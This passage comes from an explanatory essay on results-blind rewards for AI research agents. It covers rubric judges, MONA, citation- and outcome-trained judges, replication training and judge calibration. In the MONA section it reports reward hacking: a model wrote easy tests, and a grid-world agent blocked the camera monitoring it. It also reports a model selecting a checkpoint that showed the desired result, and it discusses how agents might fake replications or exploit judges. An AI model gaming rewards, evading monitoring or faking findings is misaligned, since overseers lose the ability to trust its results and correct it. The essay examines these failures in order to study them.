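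In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the problems, and considered them sounder and more likely to lead to good results. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. The method also worked in medicine, where an agent can't learn by trying treatments on patients. Across the fields tested, a panel of stronger models scored the trained models' plans 12–22% higher than the original models' plans.

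This is the best evidence here that a results-blind reward can teach something useful about planning, because the experts were not the judge that the model had learned to please. But they were still judging on paper. Experts had also preferred Claude's ideas on paper, and the experiments then wiped out that lead. Until somebody carries out the plans, the 70% shows that training made them more convincing to experts, and probably more complete, without showing that they lead to more discoveries. (The rubrics also come from papers whose methods had already worked, so they include some hindsight.)

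### When the question contains the answer

Half the rubric for the tool-instructions problem repeated the question's requirements that the system be fully automated and able to handle a large number of tools. Goel and colleagues included such items deliberately, since a good plan has to meet the stated requirements. But a model can earn credit for them by rewording the question.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be guessed from the question alone. It lowered this share to 3.7% by drawing the question from each paper's aim and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments, without the numerical results. The final criteria mostly reflected choices that the question didn't give away. About a third of them concerned the design of the experiments, which earlier rubrics had mostly left to general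 guidelines.

Wang and colleagues also tried to get more training signal from each rubric. GRPO combines ten separate verdicts into one number and applies it to every token of the plan. So before using GRPO, they had a copy of the model read the rubric and estimate how probable each next token of a plan should be. They trained the model to match those estimates without seeing the rubric, which gave it separate guidance on each token. They then used GRPO, scoring whole plans against the criteria.

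The two stages together raised the average score on five benchmarks by 5.6, 5.0 and 4.8 points for models of three sizes. This was better than using either stage alone or reversing their order. In a separate comparison using the same training method, judges preferred the model trained on the new dataset 58.1% of the time and the one trained on an older dataset 28.2% of the time.

Separating the question from the criteria removes one easy way to get unearned reward, but it doesn't show that the criteria identify good research. A language model scored the benchmark results, and many of the benchmarks used the same kind of rubric as the training. The models that Wang and colleagues tested as graders gave very similar verdicts when they graded the same plans five times, but they could have made the same mistakes each time.

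### Rewarding each step for what an overseer expects

A research plan is written before any experiments, so it is natural to judge it without results. Once a project is under way, the agent has to decide what to do next based on what has happened so far. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", presents a way to reward these decisions without waiting for their outcomes.

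Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that follow it, even much later ones. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step, training strengthens the choice at step *t* according to the total

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₜ₋ₗₐₛₜ, up to and including *r* at step *T*

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

reward for step *t* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step. The approval, *r*ᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model. Later events do not affect the reward for this step.

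Suppose an agent proposes a control experiment that will take a month. Under MONA, an overseer could judge that the experiment would rule out an important alternative explanation and reward the agent that day. The reward would be the same whether or not the control later supported the agent's hypothesis. Rewarding the proposal removes the delay and, because each decision gets its own reward, much of the credit assignment problem.

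MONA is mainly meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests made the later reward easier to get. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and whether the program later passed did not affect the reward for the tests. The model then had no reason to make the tests easy, and its programs were correct more often. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world learned under ordinary training to block the camera monitoring it. With MONA, it did the intended task instead.

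A research agent could weaken a comparison early in a project so that its own method would look better at the end. Ordinary training on the outcome would reinforce that choice, even if no overseer understood why it helped. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer approved of the comparison itself. The agent could still mislead the overseer about a single step, but *MONA* treats this as an easier problem than a plan spread over many steps.

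The same design can make the agent less capable, because it has no incentive to discover a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise. If training on short documents first did help, but overseers thought it pointless, an agent in ordinary training could discover this by trial and error, whereas MONA would discourage the idea every time. The size of the loss depends on how far the agent's best ideas lie beyond the overseer's understanding, and for a routine comparison it may be negligible. Rewarding outcomes can also discourage good ideas. In 1543 an overseer would probably have disapproved of putting the sun in the middle, but a reward for accuracy would have discouraged it too.

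Results can still influence training. An overseer who sees many similar ideas fail can start to disapprove of them, so the agent learns from those failures, though slowly and through the overseer's understanding of what went wrong. MONA also permits an immediate reward for a result, so it is results-blind only if the developer leaves positive findings out of *r*ᴵ.

### A small direct comparison

Few experiments have compared outcome-based and method-based rewards for the same research agent. *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a course project report from Stanford University, made this comparison on a small scale. The agent analysed data on gene activity, for example by counting the genes whose activity differed significantly between two groups of cells. Ma trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, changing only the reward.

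One copy got a reward only for the right final answer. The others could also earn a smaller reward at each step. The second copy's step rewards depended on basic checks, such as whether the code ran. The third copy's also depended on fixed rules for valid methods, such as correcting for the number of genes tested and choosing a statistical test that suited the data. A small language model trained to judge methods gave the fourth copy its step rewards. Ma repeated each version three times and tested it on 24 new tasks.

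| Reward | Success before training | Success after training | Best of seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| Right answer and basic checks | 22.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Right answer and rules for valid methods | 26.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Right answer and trained judge of methods | 15.3% | 36.1% | 52.8% |

The right-answer reward finished slightly ahead, but the differences are too small to show that it works better. Every version started from the same model, yet measured success rates before training ranged from 12.5% to 26.4%. The best scores are also too high, because each is the highest of seven checks.

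In all three repeats, the version with the trained judge reached its best score a third of the way through training and then got worse. Ma suggests that the agent had begun to optimize for the judge's score at the expense of the right answer. That is plausible, since the judge still scored bad steps at about 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for good ones. But the version with no judge fell just as far from its best score, so the decline may have another cause.

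The clearest advantage of the method-based rewards was that they produced more training updates. On hard tasks, all the attempts in a group often failed, so the right-answer reward produced an update in only 37 of 60 rounds on average, while both method-based rewards produced one in all 60. But the extra updates didn't lead to more right answers.

Ma also had a separate model score the agents' work on another set of tasks against expert rubrics. The agents trained with rewards for valid methods met 48% and 52% of the criteria, and the agent trained only on right answers met 25%. A fifth version casts doubt on whether rewarding methods caused this difference. Its judge malfunctioned and gave no usable score 98% of the time, so the agent had little except the right-answer reward to learn from. It still met 43% of the criteria, with large differences between repeats.

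Every version of the experiment also rewarded right answers, so it didn't test a purely results-blind reward. The tasks also had known answers, so the agent gained nothing by reporting a false discovery. The results suggest that a developer can add rewards for sound methods without an obvious loss of capability, but they can't show what would happen if the developer removed the outcome reward.

### How accurate does a judge need to be?

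Without a good experiment, arithmetic can at least show what a judge would have to achieve. Take the earlier example in which 10% of ideas are good, and an honest test is positive for 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Let *b* be the base rate, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that a good and a bad idea get a favourable verdict. The share of all ideas with a favourable verdict is *s* = *bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*. A verdict then carries this much information about whether the idea is good:

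information = *H*(*s*) − *b* × *H*(*p*) − (1 − *b*) × *H*(*q*)

*H* is the formula given earlier for the information in a yes-or-no answer. The first term is the information in the verdict, and the other two subtract the part due to luck or error. The three-term formula also works for a judge who reads the proposal and predicts whether the idea is good. If the judge is right about 77% of good ideas and 77% of bad ones, then *p* is 0.77, *q* is 0.23 and *s* is 0.284. The information is 0.861 − 0.778, or about 0.08 bits.

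| Verdict | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Share of approved ideas that are good | Information about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.21 bits |
| Best of seven analyses | 80% | 30% | 23% | 0.07 bits |
| Judge who is right 77% of the time | 77% | 23% | 27% | 0.08 bits |
| Judge who is right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 14% | 0.01 bits |

An honest test of a project gives about as much information as two and a half judgements that are each right 77% of the time, or 20 that are each right 60% of the time. A judge would have to be right about 90% of the time to match it with a single judgement. Once the agent learns to run seven analyses and report the best, the judge needs to be right only about 75% of the time to match the result. A judge as good as TASTE's human experts would therefore be slightly more informative than this corrupted outcome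 reward, and one as good as TASTE's best model would be far less informative.

Using TASTE's figures this way favours the judges, because choosing between two proposals of clearly different quality is easier than deciding whether a single proposal will work, and judges can agree with another expert and still be wrong. At the researchers' initial agreement rate of 53%, a judgement would provide only about 0.001 bits of information.

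### Information for the money

The comparison changes when cost matters, because reading a proposal is much cheaper than carrying it out. In their 2025 study, Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for a project of average length, before computing costs. They paid $50 for a review, which took about 52 minutes. The reviewers read finished papers, so reviewing a proposal would probably take less time.

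A quick machine-learning experiment costs far less than $2,660. Running eight GPUs for 25 minutes, as in the pretraining experiment on Qwen3-30B's ideas, would cost about $10 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A model judge that reasons for 5,000 tokens would cost about five cents at the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier. The table leaves out the cost of writing the proposal, which is the same in every case.

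| Source of the reward | Cost per verdict | Information per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 103-hour project, honest | $2,660 | 0.08 bits |
| 103-hour project, best of seven analyses | $2,660 | 0.03 bits |
| 25-minute experiment, honest | $10 | 21 bits |
| 25-minute experiment, best of seven analyses | $10 | 7 bits |
| Expert judge, right 77% of the time | $50 | 1.7 bits |
| Model judge, right 60% of the time | $0.05 | 210 bits |

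For projects that take people weeks, an expert's opinion provides about 20 times as much information per dollar as an honest outcome, but for quick experiments the outcome provides more than ten times as much as the opinion. Honest outcomes provide more information per dollar whenever a project costs less than about 2.6 times as much as a judgement at the 77% level.

The model judge appears to provide the most information per dollar, but its figure is extremely sensitive to its accuracy. At 53% accuracy instead of 60%, it would provide about 19 bits per $1,000, slightly less than an honest quick experiment. At 50% it would provide none, however much was spent, and TASTE's result for the best model is only narrowly distinguishable from 50%. The case for a cheap judge therefore depends on a few percentage points of accuracy that researchers have not yet measured well.

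These figures cover only the choice of ideas. A reward given before the results are known could still be worth using to encourage honest methods, even if it taught an agent nothing about which ideas work.

### Mistakes that don't average out

The arithmetic treats a judge's mistakes as random and independent. If they were, a developer could easily get rid of most of them by asking more judges. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 77% of the time, would be right 87% of the time. Nine would be right 96% of the time, more than enough to beat an honest test.

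Real judges share opinions and blind spots. If every judge overrates a fashionable technique, a panel of nine will approve it as readily as a single judge would. Nine calls to the same language model help even less, because the model gives nearly the same verdict each time.

Training the agent also changes which of the judge's mistakes matter. Suppose the judge approves 23% of bad ideas because they promise to combine several recent methods. Proposals that happen to include this promise get more reward, so they become more common, until nearly every proposal includes it. The judge might then approve 95% of the good ideas and 85% of the bad ones. Its overall approval rate would rise from 28% to 86%, while the information in each verdict would fall from 0.08 bits to less than 0.01.

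The same process corrupts an outcome reward when an agent learns to run extra analyses. The growing length of plans in Goel and colleagues' early experiments was a mild case. More capable agents may find such weaknesses sooner. In his review of OpenAI's latest model, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants.

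Developers can slow the process by changing judges, hiding the rubric or stopping training early, but they need some way to notice it. With an outcome reward, an independent replication exposes most false positives, because the second test depends on whether the idea works. A second judge exposes a false approval only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. To find a weakness that all the available judges share, a developer would have to carry out some of the approved ideas and see whether they work. The developer could use those results to correct the judge without including them in the agent's reward, though in slow fields they would still take years to arrive.

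## Can past research results replace the agent's own?

A developer can sometimes use past research results to correct a judge instead of waiting for new ones. Researchers have already tried millions of ideas, and the literature records the results of many of them. A developer could train a judge to predict those results, then use it to reward new proposals within seconds. The agent's reward would still not depend on its own results, but the judge's scores would draw on how similar ideas turned out.

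### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built such a judge from citation counts. They took 2.1 million scientific papers published up to 2024 and paired those from the same subfield and about the same time. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. They then used GRPO to train a language model to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations, rewarding it for correct predictions.

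The best judge, built on Qwen3-30B, picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training papers, it scored 83.1%. A choice counted only if the model repeated it with the papers in the opposite order, so random guessing would score about 25%. But the more cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, which made the choices easier. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so the training mostly brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one.

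The judge's skill carried over only partly to a field it had not trained on. A version trained only on computer science papers scored 70.9% on physics, up from 64.4% before training but below the 81.2% scored by the version also trained on physics.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The model reads a highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

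After training, the larger of two such models produced better ideas than it had before training for 81.5% of test papers. But three other language models picked the winners by majority vote, and nobody carried out the ideas. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations still gave a win rate of 73.0%. Most of the improvement over an even 50% therefore came from learning to produce ideas that a language model rates highly. The citation data added only 8.5 points, or 12.5 for papers published after the training period. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, Claude's ideas also looked better than the human ones before people carried them out, but not afterward.

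The judge was also trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results, but then scored abstracts for work that nobody had done. An agent might win more comparisons just by promising more impressive findings.

### Predicting which idea will work

Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract for reasons other than being right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge on experimental results. Each example described a research goal and two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The judge had to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks.

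The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searches earlier papers and summarises them. The fine-tuned model judged 77% of 1,585 newer pairs correctly, while models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts.

A paper's own method usually beats the older methods its authors compare it with, so a judge could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts. On average, the judge was right 81.3% of the time when a shortcut pointed to the better idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the worse one. For example, it somewhat favoured complex and specialised ideas. This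 bias does little harm when the judge ranks ideas from people who don't know about the judge, but an agent in training would learn to make its ideas look complex.

The closest test to an agent's situation used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, about half based on AI-generated ideas. The judge was right in 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. Wen and colleagues suggest using the judge as a reward for training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same for smaller judges but doesn't measure how well they would work in generating ideas. Zou and colleagues did train models on predicted success, and found that more accurate predictions made the models' ideas less varied.

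Newer models can predict results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programs for past Kaggle competitions. Models proposed 288 changes to the programs, and the researchers ran the changed versions. Five models predicted the new scores from the code, its old score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 82% of cases, and its predictions correlated at 0.7 with the actual changes. Its accuracy varied widely between competitions and was lowest on two image tasks.

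All five models also underestimated large changes. GRPO would cancel a uniform underestimate, because it divides rewards by their spread, but it can't remove the random errors. If the 82% accuracy held for the earlier example in which one idea in ten is good, each prediction would carry about 0.12 bits of information about the idea, compared with 0.21 bits for an honest experiment. Since a prediction takes far less compute than most experiments, it would give much more information for the same compute. But the 82% may be too optimistic, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and a model may find those easier to recognise than ideas that were meant to help but failed.

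### Giving the judge a record of failures

A judge predicts better when it can read about similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running language models, including experiments that brought no gain. It then measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked new ideas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Records from the same research setting raised the model's score from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. Records from other settings helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

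The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked ideas slightly better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). Longer reasoning helped only a little.

Past results can also mislead. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new version of an optimizer called Muon would improve a small model, because similar changes had improved others. It made the model worse, since that model already used Muon and had less to gain. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records. A judge therefore needs to understand why an idea worked as well as where it worked.

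Producing these records took about 172,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $500,000 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. A developer could use them to judge any number of later proposals, whereas an outcome reward requires a new experiment for every episode. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model predicts a program's output, and the program is actually run only when the model's confidence is too low.

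### Replicating published figures

Past results can also serve as an answer key. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) turns 100 well-known papers into 310 tasks, each with one figure hidden. The agent gets the rest of the paper and one hour on a seventh of a GPU, and has to run experiments that reproduce the figure. If the original experiment was too large for that, the agent should run a faithful smaller version.

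They trained an agent called Faraday, which has 27 billion parameters and hands most of the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its judge was also a coding agent, which could read the whole log and rerun the code. Unlike Faraday, the judge saw the original figure. It gave each attempt five scores and averaged them:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
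- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it acted with integrity

This reward depends only partly on results. The scores for the figure and the claim depend on them, but a positive finding earns nothing extra if the original finding was negative. The other three scores are for how the agent did the work, and would fit in a results-blind rubric. Because the answer is already known, the reward is available as soon as the judge finishes, however long the original discovery took.

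When the original claim is wrong, the reward can favour faking the expected result over reporting the real one. Suppose an honest agent gets the opposite result, scoring 0 for the figure and the claim and 1 for everything else. Its reward is 0.6. Suppose a dishonest agent fakes the expected result and gets caught, scoring 0 for the experiment and for integrity and 1 for everything else. Its reward is also 0.6, so faking would have the higher average reward if the judge sometimes missed it. Falck and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing highly regarded papers. They say that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that report this honestly. In the SCORE project, about half of the social science findings replicated, so the problem could be common in some fields.

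### Credit for each turn

The judge also helped with credit assignment. It gave each of the agent's turns a weight according to how much the turn had contributed. If turn *k* has *n*ₖ tokens and weight *u*ₖ, the weights are scaled so that

Σ *u*ₖ*n*ₖ = Σ *n*ₖ

GRPO then multiplies the advantage of every token in a turn by that turn's weight. Suppose an attempt with an advantage of +1 has one turn of 200 tokens that designs the experiment and one of 800 tokens that formats the figure. If the judge gives each design token three times the weight of a formatting token, the design tokens get an advantage of 2.14 and the formatting tokens get 0.71. Ordinary GRPO would give every token 1. The weights are scaled to keep the total advantage the same, so the judge moves credit between turns without making the whole update larger.

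The judge gave more weight to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, and to those that delegated work to Codex. When Falck and colleagues removed this weighting late in training, the agent's performance collapsed about 50 updates later. But they had introduced it only after about 490 of the 659 updates, so the agent had already learned a good deal without it. They also mention that another team reported negative results with similar weighting.

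### Did replication make a better researcher?

On test tasks from fields absent from its training, such as weather forecasting and chemistry, Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Faraday is a small model, but GPT-5.5 wrote its code, which makes the result less surprising. GPT-5.5 did worse alone, even after automated attempts to improve its instructions, so Faraday's direction seems to have helped.

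In one task, a network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Codex tried to set its parameters by hand, but Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, nudged its network towards the right answer and then picked a saved copy that showed the desired result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had gained from much the same kind of selection in Epoch's test.

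The same judge provided the training reward and the final scores, which favours Faraday. Human experts agreed with the judge on which of two attempts was better only about 60% of the time, though they agreed with each other about 65% of the time. These comparisons came from tasks where the judge and a simpler version of it disagreed, so they were probably harder than usual. Experts also ranked Faraday first in 29 of another 41 comparisons, which were chosen because the judge gave Faraday a clear lead. That supports the judge's clearest verdicts but doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday overall.

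The agent practised carrying out experiments that other people had thought of. Falck and colleagues argue that filling in missing details is a step towards original research, as it is for many students. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 variations on published experiments, each with a different dataset or claim. However, a model wrote the variations, and nobody checked the judge's scores on them against human opinion. Replication also hardly tests whether an agent can choose good ideas.

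### A literature made mostly of successes

A judge can learn only from the research that people recorded. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the distortion with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan subtracts 36% from 92% to get a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from an earlier replication project, and using SCORE's 49% instead would lower the gap to 0.43. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan also argues that AI systems more than double the distortion, because they tend to find positive studies, summarise them too confidently and then favour confident summaries. But Chauhan gets that figure by multiplying three rough guesses (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18), so it only illustrates the concern.

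In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, a judge trained on a journal that published only positive results would get 125 successes, 45 of them false, and none of the 875 failures. Training on pairs of papers doesn't solve this, because the judge learns which of two published ideas did better but gets few examples of ideas that researchers tried and dropped. It may therefore be unable to tell when neither idea is worth testing.

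Records of failed experiments can be very informative. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. AI companies are better placed than journals to keep such records, because their agents' logs can record every run. In fields where most work is done by hand, many failures are kept only in researchers' notebooks and memories.

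The shortage of negative findings may already affect which ideas models propose. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to suggest hypotheses for questions from recent papers. Every model proposed "no effect" hypotheses less often than the papers' human authors, who rarely proposed them either. An agent with the same tendency might never suggest that the order of training documents makes no difference, even when that is the most likely answer.

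Bao and colleagues also found that the share of medical and social science papers with no negative claim in the abstract had been falling, but rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. But if the rise continues, judges trained on newer papers will have even fewer failures in their training data.

### Ideas unlike earlier ones

Scientists' own ratings could replace citations, but they are biased too. In the same study, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. A judge trained on the ratings agreed with a scientist about which of two ideas was better 62–69% of the time, while existing automated judges were close to chance. The trained judge presumably also learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

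*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored research ideas by whether they matched later papers, to avoid relying on opinions. A model proposed 200 ideas using papers from before June 2023, and a program searched 27,589 later papers for close matches. An idea scored well if it matched a highly cited paper or one at a leading conference. Ideas from a version that read earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from a version that didn't, yet a language model judge rated the two sets almost equally. Among ideas from the version that read papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29).

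As Jiang suggests, the judge may have been too easily impressed by grand, vague proposals. But the measure also penalises originality, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score zero. The model's training data ran until December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Rubrics drawn from successful papers, like those Goel and colleagues used, may also give no credit to a different approach that would have worked as well.

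Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that accepted theory ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, but he was right, and he won a Nobel Prize 29 years later. A judge trained on the literature of 1981 would probably have treated the pattern as a mistake. A reward for results that other laboratories could reproduce would have worked better in this case, because anyone who repeated the measurement would have seen the same pattern.

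### Checking the judge against new results

A results-blind judge still needs some new outcomes, because past ones can't show whether it is right about the ideas an agent proposes now. The developer could carry out a random sample of proposals, including some the judge rejected, and use the results to calibrate the judge, so that about 80% of the ideas it rates 80% likely to work do work.

Calibrating a judge takes far fewer results than training an agent on outcomes. If a judge picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time, a developer would need to test about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from a coin toss. That is 400 projects, compared with 16,400 in the earlier example to detect one slightly useful habit. The 400 projects would cost $4,000 if each were a quick $10 machine-learning experiment, or about $1.1 million if each took 103 hours and cost $2,660. If the judge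 were right 77% of the time, the developer would need about 25 pairs. Noisy experiments would increase the number of pairs needed in both cases, and the developer would have to repeat the check as the agent learned to exploit the judge.

As with replications, someone other than the agent should run these experiments. Otherwise the judge would learn from the agent's false positives and approve more ideas like them.

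The developer also has to decide which outcome the judge should predict. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked five ways of reviewing papers by how well they predicted reviewers' scores, citations and conference acceptance, and the order was different for each outcome. Whether people or models predict citations better also depends on the sample. In that study, human scores had a correlation of 0.57 with citations, compared with 0.38 for the best model method. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), human scores had a correlation of 0.14 with citations after five years, compared with 0.21 for the best model.

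Quick outcomes are the easiest to use for calibration, but a judge that learns to predict them has the same faults. In Tong and colleagues' test, the citation counts for the 2025 papers were from July 2026, at most 19 months after publication. That is too soon to identify work that becomes important decades later. A judge calibrated on results from small language models could also favour ideas that stop working in large ones. Slower outcomes avoid some of these faults, but the developer would have to wait about ten years for drug outcomes.
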